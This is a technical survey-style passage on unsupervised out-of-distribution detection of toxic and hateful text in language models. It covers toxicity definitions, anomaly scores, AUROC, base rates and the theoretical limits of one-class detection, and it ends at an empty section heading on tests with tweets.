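# Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection of toxic and hateful text in language models

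## What toxic text, unusual text and unsupervised detection mean

Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection is a way of finding unwanted text without any examples of it. A developer collects text that people regard as acceptable, fits a statistical model to it, and flags new text that departs too far from it. The usual alternative is a supervised classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled toxic or not toxic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as a system that takes in text and generates further text probabilistically. Both kinds of detector can screen a language model's input and output, since users can type abuse and the model can generate it.

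Unsupervised detection is appealing because labelled examples go out of date. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing. A classifier trained on last year's examples may miss them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust The Typical* and argue that safety should rest on a model of acceptable text, without any catalogue of harms. Their approach assumes that harmful text is unusual. How far "hateful" and "unusual" overlap is an open question, because the first is a social judgement and the second is a statistical property.

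### Toxic text and hate speech

Toxic text is text that human raters, following a stated guideline, judge to be rude, insulting or threatening. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and separately scores attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. It became the de facto standard for research, but it will stop on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

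Even this definition left the meaning of the scores unclear. Read literally, it requires that a comment be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that raters actually followed a scheme in which either condition was enough for the label. A rude remark that keeps a quarrel going is therefore toxic under the raters' scheme but not under the published definition. The labels also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of one standard test set with a later version of the service, in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

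Hate speech has a narrower target than toxic text because it attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers attacks on people, and pejorative or discriminatory language about them, based on religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the same page. Toxicity and hate speech overlap but are not the same. Calling a stranger a fool is toxic but not hateful, while a calm, grammatical sentence arguing that some ethnic group is unfit to hold office is hate speech even though it contains no rude words.

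In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied such a definition to 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They had to follow an extensive written guideline and set their own views aside. They first practised on batches of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, reached 0.7. On the full set, all three agreed on about 93.4% of tweets. The many plainly neutral tweets probably inflate this figure, since raters disagree far more about borderline text.

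The guideline still had a large effect on what counted as hate. Tonneau and colleagues included attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate they found in German tweets. The United Nations' list of identity factors does not name political affiliation, so a rater who applied it strictly could exclude most of the German hate while interpreting every tweet the same way.

### Where a detector can look

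A detector needs numerical input, which can come from the probability of the text, its embedding, or the activations of the model that processes it.

Probability is the oldest of these. A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. (Strictly, models work on words and fragments of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of those estimates, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, write as

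$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_T\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{T-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the words of "The kettle is boiling" these probabilities: 0.05 for "The" as the opening word, 0.001 for "kettle" after it, 0.2 for "is" and 0.1 for "boiling". The probability of the whole sentence is their product, one in a million. If the last word were "bilingual", with a probability of one in a million at that point, the sentence would be 100,000 times less likely but still harmless. Each extra word multiplies the total by another number below 1, so long texts come out less probable than short ones whatever they contain. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the length of the text.

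An embedding is a vector of numbers that a separate model, called an encoder, computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A question about boiling kettles and a recipe for tea will have nearby embeddings even if they share no words. A detector can therefore use embeddings to measure how unusual a text's meaning is, whereas probability measures how unusual its wording is. Ganguly and colleagues run each text through three encoders and compare its embeddings with those of nearby acceptable texts.

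Activations are the internal vectors that a language model computes while it reads or writes text. Chen and colleagues take them from a middle-to-late layer, at the last token of the model's own reply; for some of their models, each vector has about 4,096 entries. Unlike an encoder's output, which depends only on the text, activations come from the model handling the conversation, so they may also reflect what it is about to do, such as refuse. All six models in the study were instruction-tuned, so their activations may also carry an alignment prior, a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable text that alignment training created or strengthened.

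### A supervised classifier and a one-class detector side by side

Imagine a chatbot that answers questions about gardening, and a user who asks it, "Which key is this sonata in?"

A developer builds a supervised classifier by collecting a mixed set of messages, having raters label each one as toxic or non-toxic, and training a model to predict those labels. The model learns which features go with the toxic label. The sonata question has none of these features, so it gets a low score and passes.

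To build a one-class detector, the developer gathers a reference corpus of a few thousand ordinary gardening questions and no insults. The detector turns each question into an embedding and learns where the embeddings lie. For a new message $x$, it computes an anomaly score $s(x)$, in the simplest case the distance from $x$ to the nearest cluster of gardening questions, and flags the message when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags the sonata question because it lies far from anything about soil or pruning.

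If the user now writes, "Only an idiot overwaters a cactus," a supervised classifier trained on insults will probably catch it. The one-class detector may well pass it, because the sentence is mostly about watering cacti and is close to hundreds of texts in the reference corpus. A wider reference corpus would fix the false alarm about the sonata, but it would not help the detector catch this insult, and might make the insult harder to catch if some of the added text was itself a little rude.

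Some one-class detectors instead learn only from hateful text and flag whatever resembles it, but someone has to decide beforehand which texts are hateful.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Out-of-distribution text is text unlike the reference text used to fit a detector or model. Whether the term indicates harm depends on what the reference text was, and papers on toxicity use it for three different situations.

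*Trust The Typical* uses acceptable writing as the reference text and treats toxic or hateful text as the anomaly. A flag is meant to indicate that a text may be harmful. This is the usage that matters for detecting hate without labels.

In other work, the reference text is a toxicity classifier's training data, and an anomaly is any input unlike that data, whether harmful or not. This follows Zhang and colleagues' general definition, in which the task is to decide whether an input came from the distribution behind the training data. A flag means that the classifier's output for that input should not be trusted. Polite football talk in a dialect missing from the training data would count as an anomaly, and so would abuse from a new platform.

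A third usage appears in *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites toxic passages in training data so that models learn less from them. The method learns from hate about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The test set adds hate about physical and mental disability, which the paper calls "out-of-distribution toxicity". All of this text is toxic, and the test is whether a method that has seen some kinds of toxicity can handle another.

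An insult aimed at disabled people can be classified differently under each of these usages. It is an anomaly relative to a corpus of polite instructions, ordinary input for a classifier whose training data included such insults, and an example of a new category for the method of Shao and colleagues. A good result on "out-of-distribution toxicity" in their usage is therefore not evidence that a detector can find toxicity after learning from acceptable text alone.

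### What "unsupervised" leaves to people

"Unsupervised" also has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that the normal data carry no class labels, such as each document's topic, and warn that some readers take it to mean that the detector saw no anomalous data. For toxicity, the important property is the second one, that the detector was fitted without harmful examples. People still make several choices that affect the result.

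The largest is the reference corpus. Ganguly and colleagues assembled about 40,000 texts from three collections of instructions and helpful conversation, which they describe as curated and free of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues pooled about 206,000 safe examples per model, including the safe portions of the benchmarks on which they later tested. A person or another classifier first had to sort those benchmarks into safe and unsafe text. The detector received no toxic text, but it still depended on a judgement about toxicity, because that judgement determined which texts were left out.

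An unsupervised detector also needs a threshold. An operator can set it without harmful examples, for instance at the score that 5% of held-out acceptable texts exceed, but how many false alarms to tolerate is a policy decision. Supervised tools require the same decision. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective usually chose a score threshold separately for each study and often did not report it.

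A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on its settings, including how it measures distance. In a demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic embeddings, Ganguly and colleagues measured how far each text lay from the centre of the safe ones. A toxic text was further out than a safe one 73.3% of the time by straight-line distance and 94.4% of the time by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the safe texts spreading more widely in some directions than in others. The detector of Chen and colleagues also depends on the layer, the number of clusters and how many internal features are kept. They chose the layers without tuning them against the final test, which is a useful precaution because choosing settings by their success on labelled hate would make the detector depend on labels.

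### How to read the scores

The 73.3% and 94.4% above are values of AUROC, the most common measure in this literature. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

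An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the method tends to rank normal texts as more anomalous than the actual anomalies. Zhang and colleagues tested a case in which newsgroup posts were the normal text and sentences from film reviews were the anomalies. When they scored each text by the raw probability Llama-7B gave it, the AUROC was 0.008. Length is probably part of the reason, since a short sentence's probability is a product of fewer terms and so tends to be higher. When they instead compared that probability with the one from a copy of the model further trained on the newsgroup posts, the AUROC was 1.000.

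AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to use one. Two other measures fix the threshold. FPR@95 is the share of harmless texts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones, so lower is better. The other measure is the share of harmful texts caught when 5% of harmless ones are flagged. An operator can find the threshold for this second measure using only harmless texts, whereas FPR@95 requires a set of known harmful texts, which an unsupervised detector is not supposed to need.

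Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of unsafe text at the same false-alarm rate. On activations from LLaMA3-8B, one of Chen and colleagues' unsupervised detectors reached an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a linear probe, a simple supervised classifier trained on the same model's activations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the unsupervised detector caught 45.7% of the unsafe texts and the probe caught 90.5%. These figures average three kinds of unsafe material, only one of which is toxic and hateful language.

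### Why rare hate makes most flags wrong

None of these measures depends on how common hateful text is. The usefulness of a flag depends on it heavily. Suppose that 1% of texts are hateful, and that a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of harmless texts. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are hateful and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of hateful texts, a catch rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

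$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

One per cent is a realistic figure for social media. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets and stayed below 2% in every language and country they sampled. With the same detector, about 25% of flags would be correct in their Indian sample, where 1.7% of tweets were hateful, and under 4% in their Kenyan sample, where 0.2% were. The rate in chatbot conversations may be quite different and can't be estimated from tweets.

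The share of flags that are correct, 16% here, depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every hateful text instead of 95% of them would barely raise that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would double it to about 32%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

### Harm or novelty

Evaluating these detectors requires measuring whether they catch enough hateful text at an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also requires checking whether they detect harm or novelty, because a good score on the first test does not show which.

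The difficulty comes partly from how researchers define the problem. Ganguly and colleagues define their harmful class to include adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries, so by their definition the detector on the gardening site was right to flag the sonata question. That definition may suit a company that wants its chatbot to stick to gardening, but it means the detector screens for relevance as well as harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own approach, which can give a high anomaly score to harmless text of a kind that is scarce in the reference corpus. Harmless text of a kind missing from the corpus altogether is a benign shift, and every deployed system encounters it whenever users bring up something new.

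Two kinds of test can show whether a detector is responding to harm or to novelty. A researcher can take hateful and harmless text from the same source, so that topic, length and style are weaker clues, and check whether the detector still separates them. The researcher can also add harmless text from an unfamiliar source and check whether its scores stay low. If a detector trained on gardening posts flags discussions of sonatas as often as slurs, it has learned what gardeners usually write about, even if its AUROC on hate is high.

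## What theory says about finding harm by looking for unusual text

The argument for detecting harm without harmful examples is that acceptable text occupies a limited region of the space of possible texts and harmful text lies outside it, so a text's distance from the region shows whether it is harmful. Ganguly and colleagues apply this argument to language model prompts. They argue that legitimate requests, however varied, have embeddings concentrated in one part of the space, while an adversarial prompt has to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

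### Testing the premises

The first claim has some support. Ganguly and colleagues took 10,000 embeddings of ordinary instructions, each with 1,024 dimensions, and measured each one's distance from their mean. Ninety per cent fell within a thin shell around the mean. But a shell is a weak constraint because it limits only an embedding's distance from the mean, not its direction. Distances cluster like this in many high-dimensional distributions, so embeddings of hateful text could form a shell of their own at about the same radius.

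The data alone also don't determine where the region ends. A developer usually wants a region that holds most acceptable text, say 95% of it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions meet that description. On a standard bell curve, 95% of the data lies between −1.96 and 1.96, but 95% also lies below 1.645, and 95% lies outside a narrow strip around the peak, from about −0.063 to 0.063. Most people would pick the first region, but that preference comes from an idea of what an anomaly looks like.

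The second claim fits some attacks better than hate. A string of machine-generated gibberish that gets a model to carry out a forbidden request does depart from natural language. But people who write hateful remarks mostly want to be understood, so they use ordinary words and grammar. Hate is rare as a category, at under 1% of tweets on average in the sample of Tonneau and colleagues, but this doesn't make each hateful sentence unusually improbable, since almost any sentence of more than a few words is extremely rare, whatever its content.

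The third claim also assumes that harmless text seldom lies outside the region. Benign shifts break this assumption, because a text can lie outside due to its subject, dialect, format or length, and a distance adds all of these differences together.

### The best detector compares two distributions

Suppose that a developer knew exactly how probable each text $x$ was among harmful texts, $p_{\text{harm}}(x)$, and among safe ones, $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$. The best possible score would be their ratio,

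$$R(x)=\frac{p_{\text{harm}}(x)}{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}.$$

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, which Zhang and colleagues apply to out-of-distribution detection in general. For any false-alarm rate that an operator will tolerate, flagging the texts with the highest ratios catches the most harmful ones. The ratio also gives the chance that a particular text is harmful. If a share $\pi$ of all texts are harmful, then

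$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{\pi R(x)}{\pi R(x)+1-\pi}.$$

A one-class detector learns only from safe text, so it can estimate the denominator of $R(x)$ but not the numerator. Flagging text with a low $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ amounts to assuming that the numerator is the same for every text. Zhang and colleagues describe this as assuming that anomalies follow a uniform distribution, in which a threat, a recipe and a random string of letters are equally likely. They consider this a poor assumption even for detecting a change of topic.

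Three eight-word sentences show how looking for unusual text can fail to detect hate. The third is Scots for "the child is crying because the turnips are burnt". The probabilities are invented, but their order is plausible for a reference corpus of mostly standard English.

| Sentence | $p_{\text{safe}}$ | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the tomatoes before the sun gets hot. | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-19}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
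| Immigrants should not be allowed to have children. | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| The bairn's greetin because the neeps are burnt. | $10^{-26}$ | $10^{-29}$ | $10^{-3}$ |

The hateful sentence consists of common words in a common order, so it is a hundred million times more probable than the Scots one under the safe model. A detector that flags improbable text can catch the hateful sentence only with a threshold above $10^{-18}$, which also flags the Scots sentence. Averaging over length doesn't change this because the sentences are equally long. The ratio ranks the two sentences correctly. If 1% of texts are hateful, the formula above gives the second sentence a 99% chance of being hateful and the third a chance of about 0.001%.

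More safe text wouldn't solve the problem. If abusive users adopted "neeps" as a code word for an ethnic group, $p_{\text{harm}}$ for the Scots sentence might rise to $10^{-22}$. Its ratio would then be $10^{4}$, the same as for the sentence about immigrants, and a detector should flag it. But a one-class detector would give the sentence the same score as before, because the safe corpus wouldn't have changed.

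Embeddings can reduce the problem with Scots, since a good multilingual encoder would place that sentence near English sentences about crying children. But the detector still has no numerator, so it will catch the sentence about immigrants only if the encoder happens to place hateful sentences away from acceptable ones. That separation would come from the encoder's training, not from the reference corpus.

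### Why foreign data can look more probable than familiar data

Likelihood, the probability (or, for continuous data, the probability density) that a model gives to an input, can be a misleading measure of how unusual that input is. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) address a failure that they and others had found in image models. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox.

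The same reversal occurred in text when Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.008 for film-review sentences among newsgroup posts. The AUROC rose to 0.755 when they replaced the sentences with full-length film reviews from IMDB. Both sets of text were about films, which strengthens the suspicion that length caused the reversal.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the paradox through the typical set, the collection of outcomes that a distribution tends to produce. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none, so exactly ten tails turn up in about 13% of trials and 100 heads in about one trial in 38,000. Someone who saw 100 heads would be right to suspect a different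 coin, even though that is the most probable sequence.

The same thing happens with continuous data in many dimensions. A bell-shaped distribution in $D$ dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{D}$ away from it, or 32 for 1,024 dimensions. A foreign input near the centre would have a higher density than every normal input. Le Lan and Dinh note that text has a version of this problem, because a language model's most probable outputs are often atypical. A stock phrase repeated many times may be more probable than anything a person would write.

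Researchers disagree about whether this is the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on testing whether inputs fit a learned distribution, describes three rival explanations. The failure may come from the typical set, from models estimating probabilities badly, or from likelihood depending mostly on low-level features that many datasets share and very little on meaning. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) favour the typical-set explanation, and take the success of their own test as a sign that likelihood can fail even when the model is sound.

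The third explanation seems the most troubling for hateful text. "Children should not be allowed to have matches" has six of its eight words in the same places as the sentence about immigrants. A reader judges the two sentences differently because of the other two words, but most of the factors in each sentence's probability come from the six they share. A better model of English would predict the shared words more accurately without making the hateful sentence stand out.

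### The standard anomaly scores

Several repairs change how a detector turns its knowledge of the reference corpus into a score. The simplest corrects for length. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, use the geometric mean of the word probabilities in a text of $T$ words:

$$\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right]^{1/T}.$$

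A typicality test uses the same average but flags texts that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For a single text, with $h$ as the average of $-\frac1T\log p$ over the reference corpus, the score is

$$s_{\text{typ}}(x)=\left|-\frac{1}{T}\log p(x)-h\right|.$$

This would catch the stock phrase repeated over and over, but it would not single out the hateful sentence in the table. The three sentences' average values of $-\log_{10} p_{\text{safe}}$ per word are 1.875 for the tomatoes, 2.25 for the immigrants and 3.25 for the turnips. If the reference average $h$ is 2.1, the scores are 0.225, 0.15 and 1.15, so the test rates the hateful sentence as the most typical of the three. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test succeeded in many of the difficult image cases, but that its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

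A likelihood ratio between two models tackles the missing numerator with a stand-in. Zhang and colleagues divide the probability that a general pretrained model gives a text by the probability from a copy further trained on the normal text:

$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

Features that affect both models' probabilities equally, such as length and common grammar, largely cancel. The score then measures how much less the text resembles the normal corpus than it resembles language in general. That works well for spotting a film review among newsgroup posts, but less well for finding harm, because language in general is mostly harmless. Suppose that the base model gives the hateful sentence a probability of $10^{-16}$ and the Scots one $10^{-23}$, because its training data contains more of both kinds of text than the reference corpus does. With the safe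 model from the table as the denominator, the scores are 100 and 1,000, so the Scots sentence is still ranked as more suspicious than the hateful one.

The choice of stand-in matters a good deal. Jin and colleagues compared several on four datasets of user requests, question titles and search snippets, where the anomalies were new topics. One earlier method trains the stand-in on a corpus with many words replaced by random ones. With small recurrent networks, dividing by that model's probability raised the AUROC on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, compared with length-corrected likelihood alone. An ordinary pretrained GPT-2 made a better stand-in, but the gains were modest. The plain ratio raised the AUROC from 77.8% to 79.8% on question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, but lowered it from 82.4% to 80.3% on search snippets.

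The obvious way to improve the numerator is to train it on real anomalies, as Zhang and colleagues did with spam. Their ratio worked reasonably well without any spam data, and it became competitive with the best dedicated spam detectors when they trained the numerator on spam. Doing the same for hate would require someone to identify hateful text first.

Other scores work on embeddings. For an embedding $z$, with $\mu$ as the mean of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ as their covariance, the Mahalanobis distance is

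$$s_{\text{Mah}}(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

If acceptable texts have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a text 5 units from the mean along the first scores 0.5, and a text 3 units from the mean along the second scores 3. Straight-line distance would rank the first text as more unusual. The logarithm of a single Gaussian's density is $-\frac12 s_{\text{Mah}}^2$ plus a constant, so a higher score means a lower density. A Gaussian mixture model uses several Gaussians, which suits a corpus with many topics.

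A nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about shape and uses the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest reference embedding,

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

The density near $z$ is roughly $k/(m\,V_d\,s_{k\text{NN}}^{\,d})$, where $m$ is the number of reference texts, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A large distance therefore means a low density. Both embedding scores are ways of estimating $p_{\text{safe}}$ in the encoder's space, and neither contains any information about $p_{\text{harm}}$.

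### Limits that remain with a perfect model

It would be natural to hope that these troubles fade as models improve. Le Lan and Dinh show that they needn't. Their argument starts from a principle that most people would accept: whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the units or coordinates in which a researcher records it. Density does depend on them. If an invertible function $f$ rewrites each input $x$ in new coordinates, the density becomes

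$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

The last factor measures how much $f$ stretches space locally. Where $f$ spreads points apart, density falls, even though the texts there and their numbers stay the same. In high dimensions, a small stretch can have a large effect. An encoder that stretches one area of meaning by 1% in each of 1,024 directions lowers the density there by a factor of more than 26,000.

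Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of inputs, there is an invertible change of coordinates under which the true density gives that ranking. They also show that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of one normal point and one anomalous point without changing the overall distribution. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under an even stretch along an axis, because $\Sigma$ stretches too, but it can change when the stretching varies from place to place. So when a detector works well in one encoder's space, part of its success comes from the encoder, however good the density estimate is.

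The proofs cover continuous data, so they apply to embeddings but not directly to strings of words. Le Lan and Dinh argue that how text is divided into units plays a similar role for words. If a developer treats "bairn" and "child" as the same word, the Scots sentence becomes far more probable, even though the change adds no information about which sentences are harmful.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend it for that reason, and accept that it requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

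Methods that don't rely on density also need such a guess. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter. For any detector, harmful texts could be distributed like the safe texts in the lower half of its scores, and nothing in the safe corpus rules this out. A harmful text would then score higher than a safe one in only a quarter of pairs, an AUROC of 0.25.

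Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the image models' failure to poor estimation, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that this conclusion depends on assuming that normal and anomalous data never overlap. That assumption is reasonable for images of animals and house numbers but much less so for hateful text, since the same words can belong to both classes. "They should all go home" is harmless when said about colleagues working late and hateful when said about refugees, so a perfect model of either class would give the sentence a probability above zero.

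Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when detection can succeed. They use the framework of probably approximately correct learning, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the best achievable error with high probability. The training data here contain no anomalies. They find a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy, and use it to prove that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. One obstacle is overlap between safe and anomalous text. When the same texts occur in both classes, the right decision depends on which class contains more of them, and an algorithm can't learn this from safe data alone.

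Even when the classes never overlap, detection can be unlearnable for ordinary fully connected networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a detector can in principle memorise every acceptable input and reject the rest. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so the condition technically holds for them, but a detector that relied on memorisation would have to be trained on practically every acceptable text.

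One-class detection of hate may still work despite these results. Fang and colleagues stress that some of their impossibility conditions may not hold in practice, and they give further conditions under which detection is learnable. A developer who uses a one-class detector assumes that hateful text falls mostly where the chosen encoder or model puts little acceptable text. That assumption can be correct, but the developer can't check it with safe text alone.

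### What two theorems from 2026 prove

Ganguly and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both support their detectors with mathematics, and neither set of results removes the need for that bet.

Ganguly and colleagues compute four neighbourhood statistics. Let $x_1,\ldots,x_m$ be the embeddings of the reference texts and $y$ the embedding of one of $n$ tested texts. Draw a ball around each reference text just large enough to hold its $k$ nearest neighbours among the reference texts, and a ball around $y$ that holds its $k$ nearest neighbours among the tested texts. With $B_k$ for a ball and $\mathbb 1$ for a quantity that is 1 when a statement is true and 0 otherwise, the statistics are

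$$\text{precision}(y)=\mathbb 1\Big\{y\in\bigcup_i B_k(x_i)\Big\},\qquad \text{density}(y)=\frac{1}{km}\sum_i\mathbb 1\{y\in B_k(x_i)\},$$

$$\text{coverage}(y)=\mathbb 1\{\text{some }x_i\in B_k(y)\},\qquad \text{recall}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\mathbb 1\{x_i\in B_k(y)\}.$$

Precision and density measure whether $y$ lies among the reference texts. Coverage and recall measure whether reference texts lie close to $y$ relative to the other texts in the test, so the coverage and recall of $y$ depend partly on which other texts the operator tests.

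The first theorem gives the values to expect when tested and reference texts come from the same distribution. Average recall is $k/n$, average density is $1/m$, average coverage is at most $1-(1-k/n)^m$, and average precision approaches 1 as the reference corpus grows. Ganguly and colleagues then show that the averages move when the distributions differ. If a share $\alpha$ of the tested texts falls where reference text never occurs, precision approaches $1-\alpha$. If the two kinds of text occupy the same region in different proportions, coverage falls. They give its limit as

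$$1-\mathbb E\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right],\qquad r(y)=\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(y)}{p_{\text{test}}(y)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{m}{n},$$

which is highest when the two distributions match. (The formula treats every ball as holding its average share of text, which is only roughly true for small $k$, but the fall in coverage does not depend on this.)

The test can detect a change that has nothing to do with harm. Suppose that a reference corpus is 75% questions and 25% complaints, that a new batch is half questions and half complaints, and that all the texts are acceptable. The ratio $r$ is 1.5 for questions and 0.5 for complaints. With $\lambda k=1$, the formula gives a coverage of 0.632 for a batch that matches the corpus and 0.585 for the new one. With enough texts, the test will reliably detect this difference, which reflects only the larger share of complaints.

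A detector that can tell two batches apart cannot necessarily sort single texts. In this case, the best possible score for a single text would rank complaints above questions, and its AUROC would be only 0.625, however much data the developer had. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not supply a threshold, and they fit a separate model to the four statistics to get one. They also state a minimum size for the fall in coverage when the difference is confined to a small part of the space, but the expression as printed is negative. Reversing its sign does not fix it, because the minimum for the questions and complaints would then be 0.119, while their own formula gives a fall of 0.047.

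Chen and colleagues ask how well a detector can learn the shape of safe text from a limited sample. They first pass a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The detector groups safe texts into $K$ clusters and keeps only the $k$ features that are active most often on safe text. For the feature vector $z$ of a new text, it finds the nearest cluster centre $\mu_c$ and adds up the differences on the features it kept:

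$$s(z)=\lVert M(z-\mu_c)\rVert_1 ,$$

where $M$ sets all the other features to zero.

Their theorem compares the detector fitted on $n$ safe texts with the ideal one that unlimited safe text would give. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new safe texts on which the two disagree is at most

$$\eta+L\,(\rho+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon=\Big(v+B\sqrt{2\log(4K/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{2s_{\max}/N}.$$

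Here $\eta$ is the share of safe texts that the fitted detector assigns to the wrong cluster, and $\rho$ is the resulting error in the cluster centres. $L$ reflects how many safe texts score close to the threshold, and $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. In the formula for $\varepsilon$, $N$ is the number of the $n$ safe texts expected in the smallest cluster, and $v$ and $B$ limit the spread within a cluster. The most important quantity is $s_{\max}$, the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. It is small compared with the thousands of features in total, so the sampling error can be small too. Using four times as much safe text halves the sampling error. The theorem does not bound $\eta$ or $\rho$, and it takes the autoencoder as given.

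The total number of features, $d_2$, affects only the required sample size, $n\ge 8\gamma^{-2}\log(4d_2/\delta)$. At 95% confidence, doubling the features from 16,384 to 32,768 raises this requirement by about 5%, so high dimensionality, a common worry in anomaly detection, adds little to it. The requirement depends more heavily on $\gamma$, the difference in how often the last feature the detector keeps and the first it drops are active on safe text. With 16,384 features and about 206,000 safe examples, the size of the pool that Chen and colleagues assembled for each model, the requirement holds only if this gap is at least 2.3 percentage points. That is a large gap for neighbours in a ranking of thousands of features. The detector may still work with a smaller gap, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

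Every probability in the bound refers to safe text. The bound therefore limits how far the fitted detector's decisions on safe text can differ from the ideal detector's, but not the share of hateful text that either detector misses. Chen and colleagues write that whether the geometry of safe text retains what a detector needs to tell safe from unsafe also depends on the distribution of unsafe text, and cannot be determined from local sparsity alone.

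A feature that is active only for slurs will almost never be active on safe text, so the detector will not keep it, and $M$ in the scoring formula will set it to zero. A slur can therefore affect the score only through features that are common in acceptable text. Hateful text may well disturb those features, but only tests on hateful text can show whether it does.

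## Tests in which ordinary and hateful text come from the same source

In the most demanding test of a detector, ordinary and hateful text come from one source, such as a single social network. Suppose a researcher fits a detector on polite requests to a chatbot and tests it on hateful tweets. The tweets contain hashtags, usernames and slang that the requests lack, so the detector can flag them all without responding to hate. If both kinds of text are tweets, most of those clues disappear, and the detector can no longer succeed by recognising the platform or format. If the ordinary and hateful tweets also cover the same subjects, it can't succeed by recognising the subject either.

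In real datasets, ordinary and hateful text rarely cover exactly the same subjects. Ordinary tweets may be about football, films and the weather, while hateful ones are often about immigration. A good score on tweets alone may therefore come partly from detecting the subject, but a score close to 0.5 means that the detector failed even though differences in subject could have helped it.

### Hateful tweets among ordinary tweets

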